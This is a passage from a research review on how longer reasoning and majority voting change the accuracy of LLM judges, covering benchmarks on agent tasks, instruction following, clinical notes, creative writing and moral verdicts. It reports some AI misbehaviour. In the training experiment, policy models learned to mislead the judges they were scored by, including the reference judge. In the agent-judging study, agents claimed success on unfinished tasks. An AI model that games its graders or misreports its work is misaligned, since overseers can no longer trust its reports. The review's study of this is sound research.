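| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.6% | 87.2% |

The scoring may slightly favor quick verdicts. The short prompt told judges to look only at the final answer, and the researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. A judge that reasoned through a solution and rejected it for a faulty step would lose the point if the final answer was correct. Still, if all that matters is whether the answer matches, ten tokens are usually enough and can cut the output cost by a factor of about 800.

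With only two budgets, the experiment can't show what happens between them, but results from a related task suggest that the middle of the range matters. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) capped the reasoning of a 4-billion-parameter model that was choosing from a list of options, for instance to route a support ticket. The model wasn't judging answers, but its output was similar to a judge's. Caps of up to 256 tokens brought no significant gain because the model used those tokens to restate the task. Above 512 tokens, accuracy rose steadily, reaching 94.8% at 4,096, compared with 81.4% without reasoning.

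### Do strong judges still gain?

Most of the judges discussed so far are small, and small judges have more errors to correct. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges, including several of the strongest commercial models available at the time. The judges read records of AI agents doing computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or looking something up on a website, and decided whether each agent had completed its task. Three people independently labeled each of the 1,019 records, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements.

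Sun and colleagues ran four of the judges at a lower and a higher reasoning setting:

| Judge | Settings compared | Accuracy at the lower setting | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | off and on | 77.1% | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | off and on | 85.8% | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | extra high and maximum | 87.7% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | extra high and maximum | 89.5% | 0.39 |

They conclude that extra deliberation helps weak judges by making up for too little thinking, but does almost nothing for the best ones. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the two Qwen models went from no reasoning to reasoning, while the two Claude models went from a great deal of reasoning to slightly more. We would expect the Claude models to gain less even if all four judges were equally strong.

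By contrast, GPT-5.5 kept improving in their tests as effort increased, from 88.99% accuracy at medium to 89.50% at high and 90.36% at extra high. The second increase was bigger than the first. The total gain of 1.37 points was larger than Qwen3.5-397B got from switching reasoning on, even though GPT-5.5 had fewer errors left to correct. Going from medium to extra high removed about an eighth of GPT-5.5's errors, roughly the same share that the much weaker Qwen3-VL-8B removed when reasoning was switched on.

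The total gains are small, though, at about 14 of the 1,019 records for GPT-5.5 and about four for Opus. With that many records, a single accuracy figure near 90% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Comparing the same records at each setting reduces the uncertainty, but three settings are too few to show whether accuracy was leveling off.

A judge can be too weak to benefit from reasoning on one kind of question and still gain a lot on another. The smallest model that Jayarao and colleagues tested has 0.6 billion parameters. On the hard chat questions, it scored 44.5% without reasoning and 46.6% with it, both worse than guessing. Its accuracy on the safety questions barely changed, at about 48%. On the reasoning questions, its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 70.3%, using more than four times the computation.

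### Random errors and shared errors

Parallel scaling has a more definite limit, because votes can't remove an error that a judge makes consistently.

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *IF-RewardBench*, where judges assess how well answers follow instructions. A typical instruction contains about five requirements, such as a word limit or a required format. Human annotators checked every answer against every requirement. One answer ranks above another only if it meets all the requirements the other meets and at least one more. Most requirements are fairly easy to check, though some, such as those about style, involve a degree of taste.

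The judge ranks about seven answers to each instruction. Its score is a Kendall correlation, which is 1 if it puts every pair in the right order, 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if it gets every pair backwards. Leaving ties aside, a score of 0.4 means it orders 70% of pairs correctly.

The researchers had two judges mark each requirement on a checklist as met or not met, and also compare whole answers in pairs without a checklist.

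| Budget | Qwen-3-32B, checklist | Qwen-3-32B, pairs | GLM-4.6, checklist | GLM-4.6, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.253 | 0.106 | 0.284 | 0.253 |
| Reasoning, one verdict | 0.285 | 0.129 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Reasoning, 3 votes | 0.298 | 0.147 | 0.460 | 0.297 |
| Reasoning, 5 votes | 0.296 | 0.165 | 0.484 | 0.302 |
| Reasoning, 7 votes | 0.298 | 0.163 | 0.484 | 0.304 |
| Reasoning, 9 votes | 0.294 | 0.158 | 0.480 | 0.293 |

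Most of the gain from voting comes from the first few votes, as it did for DeepSeek-GRM. Scores in all four columns level off by seven votes and dip slightly at nine, which may be chance. Even with voting, the better judge reaches only 0.484 with a checklist, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.609 without voting and human annotators scored 0.755. Using a stronger judge would have helped more than adding more votes.

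A formula that Laddha and colleagues give shows why votes run out. Suppose that each of *K* judges is wrong with probability *ε*, and that the correlation between the errors of any two judges is *ρ*. The variance of the panel's average error is then

*ε*(1 − *ε*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*

If the errors are independent, *ρ* is 0 and the variance is inversely proportional to the number of judges. If *ρ* is 1, all the judges make the same mistakes and the panel is no better than one of them. In between, a panel of *K* judges is equivalent to *K* / [1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, nine judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and so are a thousand, because the figure cannot exceed 1/*ρ*. The same reasoning applies to repeated verdicts from a single judge that tends to get the same questions wrong each time.

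Laddha and colleagues formed every panel of three from their five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best judge alone. They also had three agents criticize one another's verdicts over several rounds, and in every setup the result was less accurate than the strongest participant alone. A one-word verdict gives the other agents little to examine, so a confident wrong agent can persuade a correct one to change its answer.

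Sun and colleagues found a similar result with stronger judges. In their test, a vote among the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about a point. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 97% of the time.

The judges in that test all rely too heavily on the agent's written account. In two-thirds of their errors, they accept an unfinished task as complete, and many of the failed runs end with the agent claiming success. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's text and left only the screenshots, 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen had no consistent effect on accuracy. On the 284 hardest records, many of which had also misled trained annotators, the best judge was right 69.7% of the time and the average judge 52%.

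For nearly every record, at least one of the judges gave the right verdict. If developers could tell which judge to trust on each record, they would reach 99% accuracy. That figure is less impressive for a yes-or-no question, because whenever judges disagree, at least one must be right. A very lenient judge and a very strict one could together reach nearly the same figure without reading the records carefully.

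### More reasoning or a better procedure?

Some errors survive longer reasoning because the judge is looking in the wrong place. Many doctors now use AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, and a judge then checks the note against the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well judges find facts that the note leaves out. (Their company runs a commercial judge of this kind, which was among those they tested.)

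One test used 500 pairs of notes. Each pair has a clean note and a copy with a single error, either a missing fact or something added or altered. A judge gets a point for scoring the flawed note lower and half a point for a tie, so guessing earns 0.5 on average. Eight versions of a simple judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

Those judges had no reasoning budget, so the researchers added one, on pairs they had set aside for the purpose. A plain prompt that asked for a score out of ten went from 0.570 on omissions with no reasoning to 0.641 at medium effort and 0.670 at high effort. This is a real gain, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.15 for the full increase. How much reasoning helped depended heavily on the prompt:

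| Method | No reasoning | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Plain prompt with a list of the facts to look for | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Detailed prompt with eight worked examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Prompt written by an automatic optimizer | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 | not tested |

The last method worked best. A model first lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 on average, without seeing the note. The judge then checks, without reasoning, whether each fact is in the note. The plain prompt started at 0.570, and high effort closed less than half the gap between that and this method's score. Even with the list of facts and high effort, a judge that gave one overall score fell about 0.09 short of the fact-by-fact method and cost about three times as much per note.

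The comparison may favor the fact-by-fact method, because Fox and colleagues built the test in a similar way, by listing facts from the transcript and deleting one. To seek independent support, they had a physician, who was also a co-author, review ten notes on which a version of this method and the best simple judge disagreed. The physician didn't know which verdict came from which method, and sided with the fact-by-fact method on all ten. A separate procedure with its own prompts and list of facts also scored about 0.80.

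The gap between the two kinds of error appeared to widen with more reasoning. The judges got better at spotting missing facts, but they improved more on added and altered content, although only 20 pairs in this part of the test had errors of that kind. More time helps a judge examine a wrong statement, but nothing in the note draws attention to a missing fact, so a judge can read the note carefully and still not think of it.

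A larger budget can also help by giving the judge room to follow a detailed prompt. The optimizer's prompt told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which is the fact-by-fact method in a single run. This prompt was one of the worst when the judge had little room to follow it, with no reasoning and a limit of 1,024 tokens, but it became useful with high reasoning effort and a limit of 12,000 tokens. On the full set of notes, a majority vote over three runs flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the clean ones. It still missed most omissions, but the simple judges had shown no usable ability to find them.

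Wen and colleagues found a similar interaction. Reasoning raised GLM-4.6's score by 0.138 when it had a checklist of requirements, but by only 0.017 when it compared whole answers. The difference was much smaller for Qwen-3-32B, so a checklist doesn't guarantee that reasoning will help. On ProcessBench, judging each step separately worked better than voting on the whole solution with about the same amount of computation. How well a judge uses extra computation depends partly on whether it has something specific to check.

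Longer reasoning and the fact-by-fact rule for flagging notes both failed on one kind of omission. Clinical notes often state a fact twice, for example in the examination findings and again in the summary. If someone deletes the fact from the findings but not from the summary, it is missing where a doctor would look for it, but a search of the note will still find it. On pairs with this kind of omission, the four prompts that Fox and colleagues tested with a reasoning budget scored between 0.495 and 0.546, which is close to guessing.

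## What does longer reasoning do to verdicts about preference and value?

There is no answer key for whether a story is moving or a lie is justified. Researchers who test judges on such questions compare each verdict with a label, usually a person's choice or another model's, and report how often the two agree. This rate, which papers often call accuracy, measures accuracy only if the labels are right.

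### Agreement with a quick opinion

Suppose a person labels 100 pairs of stories after a quick read, and 80 of those labels match what the same person would choose after a week's thought. Scored against the quick labels, a judge that always gives the considered verdict gets 80%, and so does a judge that reproduces the quick labels but makes mistakes on 20 random pairs. If longer reasoning lowers a judge's score from 100% to 80%, the judge may have become worse, or it may have moved closer to the person's considered verdicts. To find out, someone would have to get those considered verdicts for the 20 pairs where the judge disagrees with the labels. A rise in score is ambiguous too, because a judge could use extra reasoning to get better at guessing what people like at first glance.

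In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested judges on pairs of short stories from a Reddit forum where people write in response to a shared prompt. They counted the story with more upvotes as the winner. They kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later, and so had less time to collect votes, and they balanced the pairs for length. They trained one generative reward model to name the winner without writing out any reasoning first. It agreed with the upvotes 78% of the time, as did their best scalar model. A version that wrote out its reasoning first agreed 72% of the time.

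Fein and colleagues conclude that the reasoning adds noise. They may be right, but when they read 50 of the pairs themselves, they noticed that the winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke. A judge that reasons carefully about character and structure might disagree with Reddit's voters for reasons that a patient reader would share. The reasoning judge may also have picked up some of GPT-4.1's taste from the GPT-4.1 explanations it was trained on, and no untrained judge in the study agreed with the upvotes more than 73% of the time.

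Labels from more careful readers remove some of the doubt. For *Beyond Correctness* (2025), eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored creative writing in English and Chinese. The benchmark has 1,800 pairs of texts without obvious errors, and in each pair at least two of three annotators preferred the same text. Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, close to chance, while the best generative reward model reached 81.8% on the English pairs. *Beyond Correctness* takes this as evidence that judging style requires explicit reasoning.

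The other results don't fit that conclusion well. Two more generative models from the same family, which also reason before they choose, scored 56.8% and 62.5% on the English pairs, while one of the scalar models scored 62.6%. The scalar average may be off, because two unrelated scalar models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Among 14 general-purpose judges, the correlation between reasoning ability and agreement was 0.08. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% at high effort, and the best of the 14 scored 68.7% and had no special reasoning mode. None of these comparisons tests the same model at two reasoning budgets, so differences in training could explain all of them.

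### Agreement with another judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built DeepSeek-GRM, varied the reasoning budget more directly in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. To avoid relying on unreliable human labels, they treated another model's verdicts as correct. This reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, running at high reasoning effort. It read answers to a wide range of instructions and scored each from 0 to 9 for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness.

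They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference score)² / 81

If the reference score is 9, a judge that gives 7 earns about 0.95 and a judge that gives 0 earns nothing. An invalid score earns −1.

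To measure agreement, Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha on 738 examples. Multiplied by 100, as here, it is 100 when two judges always give the same score and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. For the experiment on effort, they trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning that the reference judge had written at low, medium and high effort:

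| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 |
| High | 982 | 89.34 |

Each step up makes the reasoning nearly five times as long. The first step raises agreement by 6.11 points and the second by 3.35, though three settings are too few to establish the shape of a curve.

These are also three separately trained judges, rather than one judge with adjustable reasoning effort. The target was always the reference judge's high-effort score, which favors a judge trained to imitate high-effort reasoning. To keep the targets consistent, Liu and colleagues dropped any low-effort or medium-effort example whose score differed from the reference judge's high-effort score. The low-effort judge was therefore trained on about 125,000 examples, compared with 164,000 for the high-effort judge, and none of its examples were cases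 in which longer reasoning had changed the reference judge's score.

Training mattered far more than reasoning length. A 14-billion-parameter judge with no reasoning scored 41.73 before training and 87.82 after. Most of the agreement comes from learning the preferences of this particular reference judge.

#### What happened when models trained against the judges

Liu and colleagues then used the judges for their intended purpose, training three small language models by reinforcement learning to write answers that a given judge would score highly. At intervals, they had both that judge and the reference judge score the model's answers to 1,000 new instructions.

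Nearly every model eventually earned close to the maximum score of 9 from the judge it trained against. The reference judge's scores were very different:

| Judge used in training | Agreement on fixed answers | Reference judge's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference | 89.72 | rose, then collapsed |
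| 8B, reasoning learned without imitating the reference | 85.99 | rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, low effort | 79.88 | fell most severely of the three effort levels |
| 8B, medium effort | 85.99 | better, but below high effort on average |
| 4B, high effort | 85.94 | kept rising |
| 8B, high effort | 89.34 | kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the reference (middle column) poorly predicted how the reference scored models trained against that judge (right column). The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the reference more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet models trained against it ended up with low scores from the reference. With rubrics, it had the highest agreement in the table, but models trained against it scored about as poorly. With a larger non-reasoning judge, scores peaked higher and collapsed later, but they still collapsed. A reasoning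 judge could also be too small, since models trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter one still got worse, though less severely.

Even the rising scores were no sign of good answers, because the best-scoring models had learned to mislead judges, including the reference.

A test on fixed answers weights a judge's errors by how often they come up in ordinary text. If a judge badly overrates one answer in a thousand, the error barely affects its agreement score. But training a model against the judge rewards those answers, and once the model finds them it can produce them every time. A machine deliberation curve measured on a fixed set of answers therefore doesn't show how well the judge will perform once a model is trained against it. Evans expects the same drift from systems that optimize for quick human reactions, such as clicks.

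The experiment offers some support for longer reasoning, since judges did better with high effort than with medium, and better with medium than with low, both on fixed answers and in training. A smaller test with judges that compare two answers showed the same pattern. Reasoning raised agreement with the reference from 90.0% to 94.8%, and only the model trained against the reasoning judge kept getting high scores from the reference. But the standard throughout is the opinion of one model, gpt-oss-120b, so a judge that agreed with it completely would share all its mistakes.

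### When people disagree with one another

A single label per question also hides the fact that people often disagree. If three of five annotators call a post hateful and two don't, a benchmark will usually record it as hateful, and a judge that says so with complete confidence gets full marks.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, instead asked models to predict how human annotators split. They used five sets of human labels: one on hate speech, one on which chatbot answer is more helpful, and three on whether a post expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. A model read the annotators' guidelines and an item, then estimated the share of annotators who would say yes.

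They compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, whose style of reasoning comes from training on problems with checkable answers, with sibling models built on the same base and trained on human feedback. The siblings answered either at once or after a prompt to reason step by step, which made three conditions in all. They tested each condition with five sizes of model, from 8 to 671 billion parameters, two ways of getting the estimate, and prompts with and without worked examples, for a total of 60 setups.

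The clearest results come from 200 contested items in each dataset, where the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators. This table gives the average error in the predicted share, in percentage points, for prompts with no worked examples:

| Model | Helpfulness | Hate speech | Positive | Negative | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling, immediate answer | 27.2 | 23.3 | 29.4 | 27.9 | 22.3 |
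| Sibling, step by step | 20.2 | 20.7 | 23.7 | 21.7 | 19.3 |
| R1 series | 24.0 | 22.2 | 26.0 | 26.1 | 24.6 |

On contested items, the R1 models beat their siblings in only 18% of the 50 matched comparisons. Step-by-step reasoning improved the siblings' predictions in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning can help a model predict disagreement, and the R1 models' weakness probably comes from how they learned to reason. The R1 models still did better than siblings that answered immediately on four of the five datasets in the table.

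All these errors are large, and the models mostly failed to predict that people were divided. On items this evenly split, always answering "50%" would be off by at most 17 points, which is less than any error in the table.

On 1,000 randomly chosen items per dataset, where annotators mostly agreed, the R1 models were closer to the split among annotators in 62% of comparisons. But they were no better at predicting which items annotators would disagree on.

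Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its sibling model gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the guidelines and assumed that every annotator would apply them the same way, while the sibling considered how people from different backgrounds might react. R1's approach makes sense for a model trained on mathematics, where everyone who follows the rules correctly gets the same answer.

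Forcing the R1 models to continue with "Wait" rarely improved their predictions significantly. Sampling repeatedly didn't help either. When Ni and colleagues asked a model for the most likely label ten times and counted the answers, the result was further from the human split than a directly stated percentage in 98% of comparisons on contested items. Ten verdicts from one judge show how consistent that judge is, not how much people differ. Parallel scaling can therefore make a verdict steadier even on a question that people disagree about.

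Human labels remained valuable. On hate speech, a small model trained on thousands of labels was better than any of the large models at predicting which posts would be contested, with a correlation of 0.55 against 0.46 for the best large model.

If two people would still disagree after long reflection, an AI judge that reasons its way to a single confident answer will be wrong about the verdict at least one of them would reach.

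### How far do moral verdicts move?

Another way to avoid unreliable labels is to leave them out and simply record how a model's verdicts change when it reasons for longer. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), five models judged 100 moral scenarios with reasoning at its lowest setting and again with it turned on. The scenarios included trolley problems, harmless taboos and current disputes such as gene editing. Each model also named the ethical framework it was using, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties and rules). Madur took the majority of three runs in each mode:

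| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts that changed | Framework labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Few verdicts changed, and some of those changes are probably noise, since repeated runs in the same mode disagreed on up to seven of the 100 scenarios. The models changed their stated reasons more often than their conclusions. The length of their reasoning also varied widely. Claude used 33 tokens, about two sentences, so its stability is weak evidence about what longer reasoning would do.

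If reasoning led different models towards the same moral conclusions, that might suggest an endpoint that didn't depend on the model. On the 21 scenarios where the five models had not been unanimous, reasoning raised the average number of agreeing pairs of models from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Madur calls this suggestive, because it would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. The rise may also partly reflect selection, since scenarios chosen because the models disagreed the first time will tend to show more agreement the second time by chance alone. Of the 79 scenarios where the models had been unanimous, four became split with reasoning. Agreement across all the scenarios hardly changed.

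A much larger experiment also found that longer reasoning changed verdicts little, at least in one strong model. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models in 23 configurations on 20 dilemmas, with 1.35 million trials. In each dilemma, one option breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other keeps to the rule. The models rated both options on several scales, and the difference between the ratings gives a stance from −1 (fully for the rule) to +1 (fully for the greater good). Claude Opus 5's stance moved by an average of 0.06 between no reasoning and maximum reasoning.

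A flat curve may also mean that the model did no extra thinking. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls at low effort. When it had a budget of 8,000 tokens, half its responses used seven or fewer.

### Consistency as a substitute for a right answer

Consistency is a partial standard for verdicts on value questions, because it can reveal a fault whatever the right answer is. If a judge approves of an action when an immigrant does it but disapproves when a citizen does the same thing, at least one of the verdicts needs explaining. Madur included ten scenarios, each in three versions that differed only in details such as race, age or religion. With reasoning, the number of scenarios that received inconsistent verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5, and it stayed at one for the other two models.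 These are small numbers, but no model became less consistent.

A stricter test is to reverse the wording of a question. A model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" should answer "no" to "Do you oppose?". Huang measured departures from this on a scale where −1 means always answering "no", however the question is worded. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91, so its answers were almost no evidence of its moral views. Reasoning moved the score 0.70 closer to zero. In GPT-5.4-mini, however, the bias rose from 0.01 without reasoning to 0.19 at the next reasoning setting, then fell to 0.11.

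This makes it harder to claim that a model changed its moral view after thinking. If the researcher asks only one version of the question, a model that stops defaulting to "no" will appear to have changed its view. When Huang instead let models state their decisions in their own words and had a second model classify them, the decisions closely matched the stances from the rating scales.

Reasoning doesn't remove every kind of bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested models from four families for cognitive biases, with reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Bias didn't reliably decline in any of the models as the amount of reasoning they actually did increased. The reasoning models were also no less biased than matched models without reasoning.

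Another possible standard is whether a model's actions match its stated judgments. Some models say an action is wrong and then take it when a task puts them under pressure. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), researchers asked two such models to think about what was at stake before acting, with a limit of 512 tokens. As a control, they asked the models to restate the situation in detail under the same limit, without evaluating it. Thinking about the stakes brought the models' choices closer to their stated judgments than restating the situation did, so the content of the reasoning mattered here, not only its length. The result for one of the two models comes almost entirely from unfinished deliberation, because it nearly always ran out of tokens.

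None of these tests can establish that a verdict is good. A judge could be perfectly consistent and hold appalling values.

### Which way do they move?

Reasoning doesn't seem to push verdicts in any general moral or political direction. Studies that track direction find large shifts on some questions and none on others, and *Reasoning Is Not Free* found weak gains from reasoning on safety questions.

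One of the largest changes is in *PowerBench* (2026), which measures how models respond to requests that would shift power. Eight models refused less often with reasoning on. Their odds of refusing fell to 0.31 times the level without reasoning at the first effort setting, and to 0.21 times at the second. A model that refused half the requests without reasoning would refuse about 24% at the first setting and 17% at the second. The estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for the second setting is 0.08 to 0.54), but the direction is fairly clear. Whether this is an improvement depends on the requests, since reasoning might help a model see that a request is harmless or lead it to drop a sensible objection.

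Results from political questionnaires are less consistent. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that reasoning did not generally make models more moderate. Qwen's answers on economic questions moved to the left when its thinking mode was on. However, the economic score comes from only 18 questions, and it also changed with the language of the test and the phrasing of the instructions.

The most useful comparison here uses questions that people have also answered at two speeds. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (2025, revised in 2026 to add newer models), Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan asked whether someone had broken a rule when its wording and its purpose pointed in different directions. For example, if an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean, a guest in brand-new shoes breaks the wording but not the purpose, while a barefoot guest with filthy feet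 does the reverse.

They ran five models at low, medium and high effort, with 60 runs at each level. Effort made no detectable difference for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b gave more weight to the rule's purpose as effort rose. In Sonnet 5, the effect of breaking the wording fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high, on a scale where 1 would mean the wording settled every case. The shift in gpt-oss-120b also matters for the experiment by Liu and colleagues, because they used that model as the reference judge that defined the right verdict, and its verdicts can depend on its effort setting.

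Sonnet 5's curve would have wrongly predicted the direction in which people's verdicts change with more time. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of vignettes, participants had to either answer within four seconds or wait fifteen seconds before answering. The effect of the wording was larger in the delayed group than in the fast group (0.66 versus 0.48), and the effect of the purpose was smaller (0.24 versus 0.39). Nunes and colleagues suggest that the delay lets people suppress an immediate moral reaction. If so, a much longer delay might not change their verdicts any further. The delayed group also had to write a short justification, so waiting may not be the only cause.

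A model can also reproduce the human shift without deliberating. In another experiment, Nunes and colleagues told models how long they had to answer but gave them no extra reasoning. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash gave more weight to a rule's wording when the prompt told them to reflect for fifteen seconds, as people do after a real delay.

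## What shape do the curves have, and how far can they be extended?

Most of the experiments described so far tested a judge at two to six reasoning budgets. Estimating what the same judge would conclude with a thousand times more reasoning requires choosing a formula, fitting it to those few results and extrapolating. Formulas that nearly agree at the measured budgets can give very different estimates at much larger ones.

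### Three candidate shapes

In these formulas for the score, *B* is the reasoning budget in tokens, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the results.

| Shape | Formula | Beyond the measured budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *b* log₁₀ *B* | Each tenfold increase adds the same *b* points, without limit |
| Ceiling | *A* − *d* × *B*^(−*c*) | Each tenfold increase closes the same fraction of the gap to *A* |
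| Rise and fall | *a* + *b* log₁₀ *B* − *c* (log₁₀ *B*)² | The score peaks and then falls faster and faster |

A straight line may fit the results over a useful range, though it must fail eventually because no score can pass 100%. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that as models were trained by reinforcement learning to solve competitive programming problems, their chains of reasoning grew longer, and their accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the average length. Developers can fit this line early in training and use it to compare training methods without running each one to the end. The paper claims the pattern only for its own setup. Each point on the line also comes from a different stage of training, so the models with the longest chains had also learned more.

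*PlaylistEval* (2026) tests judges on very long videos, and its scores appear to reach a ceiling. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 51.7% at its minimal reasoning setting and 59.2%, 59.5% and 59.7% at low, medium and high. The paper attributes the remaining errors mainly to failures to find the relevant evidence in the video, which more reasoning about the wrong moments won't fix. However, the high setting used less than twice as many output tokens as the low one (1,948 against 1,035), which is a narrow range for concluding that the curve is flat.

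Some reasoning curves also begin with a flat stretch. The model that Li and Wagle tested showed no significant gain from its first 256 tokens, so a forecast based on that stretch would have underestimated its accuracy at 4,096 tokens by about 13 points. An S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at a ceiling, could fit this pattern. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses this kind of curve for training computation, so only its formula carries over to reasoning.

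### Extending three results to a million tokens

Liu and colleagues compared three effort levels in judges trained to reproduce a reference model's scores. Agreement with the reference rose from 79.88, out of a maximum of 100, at an average of 43.2 tokens to 85.99 at 200.3 and 89.34 at 981.6.

The steps are not quite equal, so it helps to convert each one to a gain per tenfold increase in budget:

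- low to medium: 6.11 / log₁₀(200.3 / 43.2) = 9.2 points
- medium to high: 3.35 / log₁₀(981.6 / 200.3) = 4.9 points

The gain nearly halves from one step to the next. We can continue at the last slope, assume that the gains keep shrinking in proportion, or fit the formula that rises and falls:

| Budget in tokens | Straight line at the last slope | Ceiling | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 94.2 | 91.6 | 88.8 |
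| 100,000 | 99.1 | 92.5 | 81.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 103.9 | 92.8 | 68.5 |

The straight line passes 100, which is impossible, at about 154,000 tokens. The ceiling formula, 93.0 − 61.1 × *B*^(−0.408), levels off at 93. The third formula peaks at 89.9 with a budget of about 2,600 tokens. The three forecasts are within six points of one another at 10,000 tokens but span 35 points at a million.

Both curved formulas pass exactly through all three results, but this is not evidence for either, because a formula with three adjustable constants can usually fit three points.

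The calculation only illustrates the problem, because the results come from three separately trained judges. A serious forecast would need one judge tested at many budgets spread over several powers of ten. Researchers could then fit a formula to the results for the smaller budgets and check whether it predicts the results for the largest ones.

Few studies cover as wide a range of budgets as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave models between 10 and 1,000 times the usual budgets, up to 30 million tokens per attempt in the main experiment. Scores on research-level mathematics, expert knowledge questions and tasks in a computer terminal kept rising well past the usual stopping points, while other scores rose less. The researchers warn that the test itself may cause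 an apparent plateau, for example through a time limit or a cap on the number of turns.

Their models were solving problems and used much of the budget to run tools and submit revised answers. Each call to a model had at most 16,000 reasoning tokens, so the rising curves provide little evidence about a single chain of thought running to millions of tokens.

### Where majority voting ends up

For parallel scaling there is no need to guess a formula, because the endpoint follows from simple probability. Suppose that a judge choosing between two answers is right about a particular question with probability *q*, and that its runs are independent. As votes accumulate, the share of right votes settles at *q*, so the majority is almost certain to be right if *q* is above one half and wrong if it is below. At exactly one half, the vote remains a coin flip. Over a set of questions, this gives

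final accuracy = share of questions with *q* > ½ + half the share with *q* = ½

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Yi Liu, 2026) derives this limit and bounds the accuracy of a vote over a finite number of verdicts. The limit can be far from the accuracy of a single verdict. If a judge is right 51% of the time on every question, its accuracy rises from 51% toward 100% as the vote includes more verdicts. If it is always right on half the questions and right 49% of the time on the other half, its accuracy falls from 74.5% toward 50%.

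A mixture of questions can also make the curve change direction. Suppose that a judge is right 70% of the time on each of the easier questions, which make up 70% of the set, and 40% of the time on each of the harder ones:

| Votes | Easier questions | Harder questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 61.0% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 26.7% | 71.1% |
| 23 | 97.9% | 16.4% | 73.4% |
| 31 | 99.0% | 12.8% | 73.2% |
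| 101 | 100.0% | 2.1% | 70.6% |
| No limit | 100.0% | 0.0% | 70.0% |

To see why accuracy turns at 23 votes, consider what two more votes can do. They change the outcome only if the existing majority leads by a single vote and both new votes go against it. Going from 2*k* − 1 votes to 2*k* + 1 changes accuracy on a question by

*C*(2*k* − 1, *k*) × [*q*(1 − *q*)]^*k* × (2*q* − 1)

where *C*(2*k* − 1, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* votes out of 2*k* − 1. The sign depends only on whether *q* is above or below one half, so accuracy on a single question never changes direction. For the whole set, the gain on the easier questions is proportional to 0.28 × 0.21^*k* and the loss on the harder ones to 0.06 × 0.24^*k*. The gain starts out larger but shrinks faster, and from *k* = 12 the loss exceeds it. The harder questions lie closer to one half, so they take longer to settle and go on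 getting worse after the easier ones have almost stopped improving.

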